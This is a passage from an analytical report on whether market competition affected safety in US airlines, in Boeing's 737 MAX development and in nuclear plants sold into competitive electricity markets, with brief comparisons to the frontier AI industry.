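In February 1996, FAA staff suggested making ValuJet reapply for its certificate, but the agency let it keep flying. The FAA grounded the airline in June, a month after the crash. ValuJet returned to service that autumn with fewer aircraft, and in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took that name. One crash can't show that low fares cause accidents, but ValuJet had grown faster than its managers or the FAA could supervise. Competition gave it a reason to grow that fast, and the Act had removed the controls on routes and entry that would have prevented such growth.

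### What a crash costs an airline

An airline's share price falls only slightly, on average, after a fatal crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. For the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, which Rose converts to about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurers pay for most of the direct damage, so this loss mainly reflects what investors expect to happen in later years, such as higher premiums and fewer passengers.

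Shares fall further when the airline seems to be at fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that shares lost an average of about 2.3 percent over two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error. Regulation (1987), a policy magazine, reported that share prices did not react to other crashes. Rose is more cautious, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same reaction to both kinds of crash. Extra insurance premiums explain a third to a half of the loss after crashes caused by pilot error.

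Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no sign that passengers avoided an airline after a crash in the years before deregulation. After deregulation, they estimated that an airline lost about 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic following a crash, mostly within two months. Competition may have increased the loss by giving passengers more airlines to choose from. But the estimate comes from only 13 crashes, and its statistical significance is marginal at best.

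The estimates of lost ticket sales also don't fit well with the share prices. Moses and Savage put lost sales at about $40 million for an average airline, and Rose puts them at over $100 million in 1990 dollars, with enormous uncertainty. Both figures are several times the loss in share value. Either investors did not expect passengers to stay away, or the estimates are too high.

The social cost of a crash is much greater than the loss to shareholders. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $1.25 million, the figure Bylow and Savage use, the deaths alone cost $125 million. A $12 million loss to shareholders would be about a tenth of that. Many crashes in the sample killed fewer people, which would raise this fraction, but US agencies now value a life at more than $10 million, which would lower it.

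Insurers pay much of the rest, so they have a reason to demand safer flying. McKenzie relies on this when he cites an estimate that airlines paid 22 percent less for insurance than they would have without deregulation. But Moses and Savage write that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record, so a careless airline can pass part of its cost to careful ones. Insurers do charge individual airlines more after crashes caused by pilot error, but they don't do so before a crash.

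Reputation may still matter even when a crash provokes little reaction, because every airline carries some risk and a single crash may reveal little about how careful an airline is. Rose points out that if passengers and investors would abandon an airline they knew was cutting corners, airlines would avoid doing so, and researchers would rarely see the punishment. ValuJet only partly fits this idea, because passengers abandoned it after regulators had exposed problems that passengers could not have found themselves.

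### Silence in advertising, cooperation behind it

Similar airlines in the same region usually have safety records that are statistically indistinguishable, and they rarely mention those records in advertisements. Yet Savage shows that, in theory, two airlines would both be more profitable if one offered very high safety at a high fare and the other offered less safety at a low fare, because they would no longer be selling the same thing and competing only on price.

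Crashes are too rare for passengers to learn which of two large airlines is safer, so airlines can more easily compete on things passengers can see, such as convenient timetables or wider seats. Passengers' ignorance should also tempt airlines to cut safety while charging the normal fare. Savage thinks one reason airlines do not all cut safety to the minimum is that passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline, even if they can't rank the others.

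Mentioning safety can also remind passengers of danger. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by the 1930s airlines had an unwritten rule against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert quoted by Gioino says this persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

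An airline's crash can also hurt its rivals. A study that Savage cites found that airlines involved in crashes in Taiwan lost about 22 percent of their monthly traffic for two and a half months, and other airlines temporarily lost about 5 percent. If a rival's crash frightens away your passengers, and being safer wins you few new ones, you lose little by telling the rival about a danger you have found.

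Airlines did not always share safety warnings with each other. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

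The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and dangers to NASA, the US space agency, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA runs the system because people would be less willing to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

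Counts of near collisions from before deregulation show how much protection from punishment affects reporting. From 1968 to 1971, the government did not punish people for near collisions they reported. McKenzie gives totals of 559 reports in 1965 and 2,230 in 1968. When the protection ended, reports fell 83 percent, from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972. Most of that drop was probably due to people not reporting near collisions, since flying can't have become that much safer in a year.

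Airlines later began to share data from the aircraft themselves. Recorders log speed, height, engine power and hundreds of other measurements, and analysts look for warning signs such as landing too fast. The FAA promised not to punish airlines or crews for most of what the data revealed. In 2007 it launched a system that combines these data with safety reports from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the system. Each airline can compare itself with the average but not with a named rival.

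Suppose ten airlines each get one terrain warning a month on the approach to the same airport. Each airline may treat its warnings as isolated events, but together they get 120 a year, which suggests that the approach itself is dangerous and that the FAA should redesign it.

In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. A presidential commission had called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The team studied past accidents, estimated how much risk each remedy would remove, and agreed on which to adopt. These included new training and cockpit systems that warn of high ground ahead.

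The team says that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. Fatal accidents became much rarer, but the team was not responsible for all of the improvement. The FAA made the ground warning systems compulsory, and airlines retired older aircraft. There was also no group of similar airlines outside the programme for comparison. The figure supports the claim that flying became safer while rivals cooperated, but it is weaker evidence of how many lives the cooperation saved.

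### The record to 2026

Flying kept getting safer after the studies of the 1980s. Savage cites Barnett's estimate that the risk of death on airlines from wealthy countries was about 1 in 14 million flights between 2000 and 2007. That is about half the US risk in the first years after deregulation, though the two figures cover different groups of airlines.

In February 2009 a propeller aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 49 people on board and one on the ground. Colgan Air, a regional airline, was operating the flight for Continental. The captain had reacted wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly, and investigators also raised concerns about crew fatigue and training. Congress then required airline pilots to have much more flying experience. As with the earlier problem with commuter airlines, passengers who had bought a ticket from a large airline were flying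 with a smaller one they might never have chosen.

For almost 16 years afterwards, no US passenger airline flying under the main airline safety rules had a crash that killed more than one person. Accidents on these airlines killed two passengers in that time, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

This record ended on 29 January 2025, when a US Army helicopter and a regional jet operated for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army in designing the airspace, overseeing safety and managing risk.

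AVweb reports that the main cause of the collision was a helicopter route that passed very close to the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways. Several organisations had also failed to deal with known risks. *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*, a CNN report by Skores, likewise describes failures across different parts of government. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and their departments, and none to an airline.

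There were warning signs in the data before the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about one nautical mile of each other, and less than 400 feet apart vertically, 15,214 times in just over three years. On 85 of these occasions they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Collecting data about near misses isn't enough, because somebody with the power to move the helicopter route also has to act on the data.

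Airline competition may have contributed indirectly to the collision, since cheaper fares had increased traffic. Moses and Savage had warned in 1990 that deregulation was sending more flights through airports and an air traffic control system that the government had not expanded. But competition was not the main cause. Airline growth did not determine where the helicopter route ran, and the FAA could have moved the route without raising fares.

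### Did competition make flying safer?

The record clearly shows that safety improved while competition was strong, which is the weakest of the three claims people make for competition. Even *Airline Safety*, a defence of deregulation by the Heritage Foundation think tank, accepts that safety kept improving at about the same pace as before and that deregulation did not necessarily cause the improvement.

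There is good but incomplete evidence for the stronger claim that competition did not slow the improvement in safety. The trend in accidents and the fall in equipment failures both support it. But Barnett and Higgins argued that without deregulation, all US jet passengers would have faced the established airlines' risk of 1 in 11.8 million. The actual risk was 1 in 7.4 million, so by their reasoning deregulation raised the risk by about 60 percent.

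McKenzie objects that deregulation may have made the established airlines safer, for example by giving them more flights and therefore more experience. He also doubts that the government would have kept out every new airline, since it had begun to relax its controls before 1978. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the effect was zero, and three fatal crashes at the new airlines are too few to settle the matter. Deregulation probably didn't greatly slow the overall improvement in safety, but it may have slowed it modestly, especially at new and small airlines.

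It is hard to test whether competition caused the improvement, because the Airline Deregulation Act applied to the whole country at once and left no suitable comparison group. New aircraft, stricter rules for commuter airlines and better air traffic control also arrived in the same years. Confidential safety reporting had begun two years before the Act, and the later pooling of flight data depended on airlines cooperating with their rivals.

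Competition probably did save lives in another way, because lower fares persuaded some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is far more dangerous over the same distance. Bylow and Savage estimate that deregulation reduced driving between cities by 2.2 percent and prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year, more than the number of deaths in airline accidents. Other estimates range from about 27 to 1,700 deaths prevented a year. Rose considers the highest estimate implausible because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. These lives were saved by lower fares, which an airline could have offered without spending more on safety.

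## Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Airlines don't build their own aircraft, so passengers' safety also depends on how manufacturers compete. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. In 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Many people blamed Boeing's rivalry with Airbus.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the aircraft's development. Its judgements come from one party, but many of its findings are based on Boeing's emails and presentations.

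### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, a design from the 1960s. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he didn't expect to put new engines on it. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

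That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July American ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos, and agreed to buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them a re-engined model that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched that model, the MAX, in August. An industry analyst put the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

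Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 MAX aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have taken about 7 to 8 percent of that.

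The promise affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading that pilots could check against the sensors, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA eventually approved a computer course of about two hours.

### Software that trusted one sensor

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward than the old ones. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which can make the wings lose lift (a stall). Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

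MCAS responded to the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing employees noticed parts of this problem years before the crashes, as the House committee found.

| Date | What happened at Boeing |
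|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and training |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor |
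| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speed; hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, employees raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that a warning of disagreement between the sensors did not work on most MAX jets, and later agreed to wait until 2020 to fix it |

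Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the 10-second result, and the rules did not require it to. The FAA officials who approved the change to the manual learned of the more powerful MCAS only after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

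Boeing also kept its own managers poorly informed. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the more powerful version of MCAS. He told the committee he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. This saves public money and uses the people who know the design best, but the manufacturer still pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four authorised employees knew about the 10-second result, and the committee found no evidence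 that any of them told the FAA.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten countries and regions, also criticised this arrangement. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

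More inspectors might not have been enough, because the rules were weak. The panel found that the FAA had followed its process for approving changes to an existing aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address how the changes worked together or how pilots would react. In February 2019, the agency's draft review of MCAS found no violation of FAA regulations.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a repaired sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The following day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

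Within days Boeing and the FAA sent advice to pilots that did not mention MCAS by name. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's estimate had covered a future fleet of thousands over several decades, but fewer than 400 MAX jets were in service by then, so a second crash this soon suggests that even that alarming estimate was too low. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

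### How much was competition to blame?

Competition clearly influenced what Boeing built. American's order changed Boeing's plans within months, and because Boeing wanted to match Airbus on cost, its managers had a reason to avoid anything that might require more pilot training. It is harder to show that competition caused the crashes.

Airbus offers a rough comparison. It competed for the same airlines and also put new engines on an older design, but its A320neo entered service in 2016 without a similar disaster. The A320 was easier to update because it stood higher off the ground and already had more modern flight controls. Airbus was also ahead, while Boeing was losing customers. In the AI race experiment, participants who had fallen behind, as Boeing had, took more risks.

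Without Airbus, Boeing might have designed a new aircraft at its own pace, but that would not have guaranteed safety. Regulators grounded Boeing's all-new 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found flawed assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, and the House committee later found similar problems with the MAX.

Boeing was not short of money, unlike the small airlines whose accident rates rose when their profits fell. The committee cites research by the economist William Lazonick showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, over four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Rivalry with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry better than it explains the cost-cutting, which also reflected how much managers wanted to pay shareholders.

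Of Boeing's decisions about MCAS, the reliance on one sensor is the hardest to explain by competition. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker used two. Boeing switched the MAX to both after the crashes. A more complex two-sensor system might have drawn attention to MCAS and threatened the promise on training, but faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react seem at least as important.

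Competition gave Boeing a motive to play down MCAS, and Boeing was able to do so because the FAA had delegated certification work to it and because it concealed test results from the agency. If the FAA had known about those results and insisted on changes, Boeing would probably still have sold a re-engined 737, with two sensors feeding MCAS and some simulator training for pilots. The FAA's decisions mattered even more in the second crash, because by then the agency had its own estimate of the danger.

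Airlines are expert buyers, but they could not protect their passengers either, because they could not judge a system that Boeing had left out of the manual. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one airline, which news reports later identified as Lion Air, out of requiring simulator training for the MAX.

After the crashes, airlines could not easily switch away from Boeing. Airbus had years of unfilled orders, and switching manufacturers meant retraining pilots and mechanics. Southwest flew only 737s. In June 2019 IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent to buy 200 MAX jets while the model was grounded, partly to avoid depending on Airbus. With only two manufacturers to choose from, airlines could push Boeing hard on fuel costs and delivery dates before ordering, but could do much less to punish it for a dangerous aircraft afterwards.

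### What the crashes cost Boeing

By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it nearly $19 billion. If avoiding simulator training saved the company $400 million, the most it could have owed Southwest in penalties, the risk made financial sense only if the chance of such a loss was below about 2 percent. Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, more than $35 billion in total, though the pandemic, a strike and troubled defence contracts caused much of this.

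The legal penalties were much smaller. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to avoid trial for fraud. Most of this went to airlines, and $500 million to victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, which prosecutors based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person charged.

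In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The NTSB held Boeing responsible for inadequate training and oversight in its factory, according to Revill's *Boeing to Boost Monthly 737 Production Further in 2026*. Prosecutors then said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The government settled for another $1.1 billion in 2025 and dropped the case over the objections of many victims' families, so Boeing entered 2026 without a criminal conviction for the crashes.

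The FAA responded to the panel failure by limiting MAX production to 38 a month. By May 2026 Boeing had passed a review that allowed it to raise production from 42 a month to 47 (The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*). In October its chief executive said that stabilizing production at that rate was taking longer than expected, and postponed the next increase to late 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026)).

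Boeing has also fallen behind Airbus. The two companies delivered almost the same number of airliners in 2018. In the first ten months of 2026, Boeing delivered 524 and Airbus 621, according to AviationPros' *Boeing's Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026), and Airbus took 1,376 gross orders to Boeing's 828. Boeing was also cutting about 5 percent of the workforce in its airliner business. However, customers are still waiting for its planes. HeadTopics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026) lists 4,654 unfilled orders for 737s, or over eight years of production at 47 a month.

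### Do corner-cutters prosper?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In its online supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they reject the hope that careless AI companies will be too incompetent to be dangerous, because cutting corners often helps companies compete. They note that Volkswagen and Boeing were giants before their scandals and still are. Even after massive settlements, they argue, it isn't obvious that a culture of cutting corners has made either company less competitive.

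A company can be careless and still very capable. The MAX had over 3,600 orders when the FAA certified it, and was Boeing's fastest-selling aircraft. But the claim that carelessness did not make Boeing less competitive is much weaker. Boeing's first $19 billion of losses was well over twice the roughly $7 billion it saved by not designing a new aircraft, and it now sells fewer aircraft than Airbus. Boeing's survival also owes a lot to airlines having only one other large supplier, so it is poor evidence that cutting corners would be profitable in a market with more choice.

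An older case supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed raced to sell similar wide-body jets. A cargo door on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 blew open in 1972, and the FAA accepted a voluntary fix instead of ordering one. In 1974 the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people, as many as the two MAX crashes combined. The DC-10 still outsold Lockheed's TriStar, partly by luck, because the TriStar's engine supplier had gone bankrupt and delayed it. Lockheed stopped making airliners.

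Flying became much safer overall despite these disasters, but that trend gave little warning about the MAX. Before its grounding, the model had roughly three or four fatal crashes per million flights, many times the rate of the 737s it replaced. Neither crash involved a US airline, so the accident rates that economists use to judge US deregulation do not include them. The worldwide grounding probably prevented many more deaths, but regulators ordered it only after the second crash.

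## US nuclear plants sold into competitive electricity markets

The worst accident at a US nuclear power station was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Twenty years later, companies that sold power in competitive markets began to take over about half of the country's reactors, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The other half stayed under price regulation, so economists had a comparison group, which they lacked for airlines. But meltdowns are so rare that even with a good comparison group, economists can't measure a change in their probability. Some of the harms people fear from frontier AI would be equally hard to measure.

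### From regulated prices to market prices

For about forty years, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) explains how this weakened the incentive to run reactors well. State commissions set electricity prices to cover a utility's running costs plus a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility burned more coal or gas, and the commission raised prices to cover the extra cost. Commissions rarely made the utility pay, because they could not easily tell bad luck from bad management and did not want to appear to punish a cautious shutdown.

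Starting in the late 1990s, many states let power companies compete and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, still licensed and inspected every reactor and could order it to shut down.

A plant that sells its electricity at market prices loses revenue whenever it shuts down. A typical plant with two reactors produces 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour, worth $120,000 at the price Davis and Wolfram use. Shutting down saves only about $14,000 an hour in fuel, and the owner still has to pay the staff. A fault that shuts the whole plant for two weeks therefore costs the owner over $35 million, which would pay for a lot of preventive maintenance.

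The same figures give an owner a reason to put off a shutdown that safety requires. A regulated utility could usually pass the cost of prudent safety work on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices had to earn that money back. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 review by Vicki Bier and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expected owners to spend more on equipment that kept a plant running and perhaps less on "gray areas" that did not seem essential to production.

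### Comparing sold and unsold reactors

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested which effect was stronger. To measure safety, she counted "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power, such as emergency shutdowns, that point to a malfunction. She also counted fires and the NRC's penalties for more serious violations, and examined workers' radiation exposure.

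Her method, difference-in-differences, works like the earlier comparison of open and protected ferry routes. It uses the change at unsold reactors as a rough estimate of what would have happened at the sold ones anyway, and subtracts it from the change at the sold ones. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

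That assumption is fairly reasonable here. Davis and Wolfram note that utilities sold nuclear plants in every state where regulators pushed them to sell power stations, except California, so owners did not simply pick their best reactors for sale. The states that opened their markets may still have differed from the others. For example, if their reactors had been badly run, those reactors had more room to improve under any owner.

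Hausman found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold, relative to those that were not. In a summary for the London School of Economics, she reports reductions in all four measures after allowing for differences in the reactors' size and technology. She describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but says they hold up when she changes the details of the method.

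Suppose the sold reactors have 50 fires in the five years before the sales and 40 in the five years after. That is a 20 percent fall, but random variation alone would often produce a change of about 10 fires in either direction. Fire counts at the unsold reactors also vary randomly, which makes the comparison even less precise.

Davis and Wolfram estimate that the sold reactors also increased their output by 10 percent, mainly because they shut down less often and for less time. This is the best-supported result about the sales, and *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated it. The extra running time also makes the safety record look better, because a reactor that runs 10 percent longer with the same number of faults has about 9 percent fewer faults per hour of operation.

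Davis and Wolfram found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns at the sold reactors too. The drop was not quite statistically significant, but their estimate ruled out an increase of more than 5 percent.

These studies measure the effect of new owners as well as market prices. Many of the buyers ran several nuclear plants and may have run them better than a utility with one or two reactors would. Davis and Wolfram found that such consolidation explained very little of the rise in output, but that doesn't show whether it helped safety.

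### Results that depend on two years

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. The effect was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) addressed their criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same journal.

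The typical sale took place in 2001, seven or eight years before 2008 and 2009. Better management might take that long to reduce faults, but a result that depends on two late years could also come from chance or some other change in those years. An insignificant result means only that the data can't distinguish the effect from zero, not that the sales had no effect.

Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so it doesn't affect Hausman's findings on fires, penalties and radiation. Those measures have their own problems. For example, the number of penalties depends partly on how strict the inspectors are.

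Whether competition made reactors safer is therefore uncertain. There is much better evidence that it did not make small faults more common, because neither side in the dispute found a significant increase, even though the sold reactors were running for more hours. This evidence that competition didn't slow the improvement in safety is stronger than the airline studies could offer, but it covers only events that happen often enough to be counted.

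### From small faults to meltdowns

Meltdowns are too rare for any study to observe whether the sales changed the risk of one. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) cites an NRC estimate from the 1980s that each reactor had a 0.03 percent chance of a meltdown per year. At that rate, there would have been an 87 percent chance that none of the 48 sold reactors melted down in ten years. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would still have been 75 percent. Ten years without a meltdown would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the risk had doubled.

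Engineers can instead estimate how likely each part of a reactor is to fail and combine the results, but the combined estimates vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell cite estimates for particular plants that range from 0.0002 to 0.1 percent a year, a factor of 500.

Hausman presumes that the small events she counted become more common when the risk of disaster rises. That is reasonable if the same carelessness causes both, but the two can also move in opposite directions. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. In simplified form, the yearly risk of a meltdown is

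*f* × *p*

where *f* is the number of initiating events a year and *p* is the chance that the cooling then fails. Suppose a reactor has one such event a year and *p* is 1 in 10,000. A new owner halves the number of events but neglects the backup pumps, so *p* rises to 3 in 10,000. The meltdown risk goes up by half, while a study that counts events finds a large improvement.

An owner has more reason to reduce *f* than *p*, because every unplanned shutdown costs money, while a broken backup pump costs nothing until someone needs it or an inspector finds it. Hausman therefore considers strict safety regulation essential to her result, which she thinks might not hold under weaker rules.

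Small faults gave little warning of the danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been scoring well on the NRC's performance indicators. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of the year, but its owner argued for waiting until a planned refuelling, and they settled on February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Utilities still owned the plant at the time, so the incident isn't evidence against the sales.

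### Cost-cutting at Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities, which ran the three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut, had once been a leading nuclear operator. In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its list of troubled plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one reactor shut down in February because of problems with the screens that keep debris out of its emergency cooling system, and another in March because of a valve problem. From July, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart any of the three.

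In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal trace the shutdown to ten years of aggressive management. Over that period, equipment failures became more serious and the NRC took action more often, while the company's earnings, share price and executive pay generally improved. The company faced the costs only at the end, when checking two of the reactors against their design records and making corrections took 300 people at each for two years and cost more than $500 million. The third reactor never reopened.

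Sources disagree about whether cost-cutting caused the decline. The NRC's 2001 review quotes GAO's finding that managers had put off maintenance to trim costs "in the face of future competition". A council advising the State of Connecticut also blamed cost-cutting by senior managers, relying partly on public comments and whistleblowers' allegations. But Bruce Kenyon, whom the company hired in 1996 to run its nuclear plants, said its spending had been in line with the rest of the industry and blamed poor leadership and inefficient procedures. A plant can spend an average amount and still neglect important repairs, so his explanation and GAO's may both be partly right.

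One whistleblower, the engineer George Galatis, had complained that Millstone moved hot fuel out of a reactor sooner than its licence allowed. Doing so shortened its refuelling shutdowns. Economists count shorter shutdowns as greater efficiency, usually correctly, but they can't tell from output figures alone how an owner achieved them.

Millstone declined while it was still under price regulation. This suggests that managers may start cutting costs before competition arrives, but it doesn't show how companies behave once they sell at market prices. Dominion Energy bought the plant in 2001, after most of the repairs, so some of the improvement at sold reactors may have begun under their old owners.

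### Inspectors, peers and insurers

The companies that bought reactors joined an industry that outsiders and rivals already watched closely. NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant, but they don't catch everything. Inspectors were at Millstone throughout its decline. The NRC's 2001 review quotes GAO's criticism that the agency had failed to "aggressively act on identified problems".

The operators also inspect each other. A few months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams include experienced staff from other companies and visit and grade each plant about every two years. The grades aren't public, but other companies' chief executives see them. The pressure comes from peers because electricity buyers can't choose the output of a safer reactor, as car buyers can choose a car with a better crash-test rating.

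Operators have good reasons to cooperate on safety. Bier told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that a serious accident at one plant would be a disaster for the whole industry. Nuclear plants also compete with each other less directly than airlines do. Each sells nearly all the power it can produce at the market price, so an operator loses few sales by helping another plant run safely.

Peer pressure worked best when the regulator backed it up. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had been criticising the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown it sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top two executives left.

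The operators also insure each other's plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. It covers damage to a plant and the cost of power lost during a long shutdown. Members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a direct interest in each other's maintenance. The insurer considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

Insurance for damage outside the plant gives owners a weaker incentive for safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each owner buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the owners of all reactors contribute up to a limit, and they owe nothing beyond the combined total. Dubin and Rothwell put this cap at about $660 million in 1987, and by 2024 it was about $16 billion.

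The cap is still small compared with the damage from the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns would cost 13.5 trillion yen, nearly $120 billion at the time. If an accident did that much damage in the United States, the owner of a single failed reactor would lose the reactor and contribute about $160 million beyond its private insurance, or about 0.13 percent of the damage.

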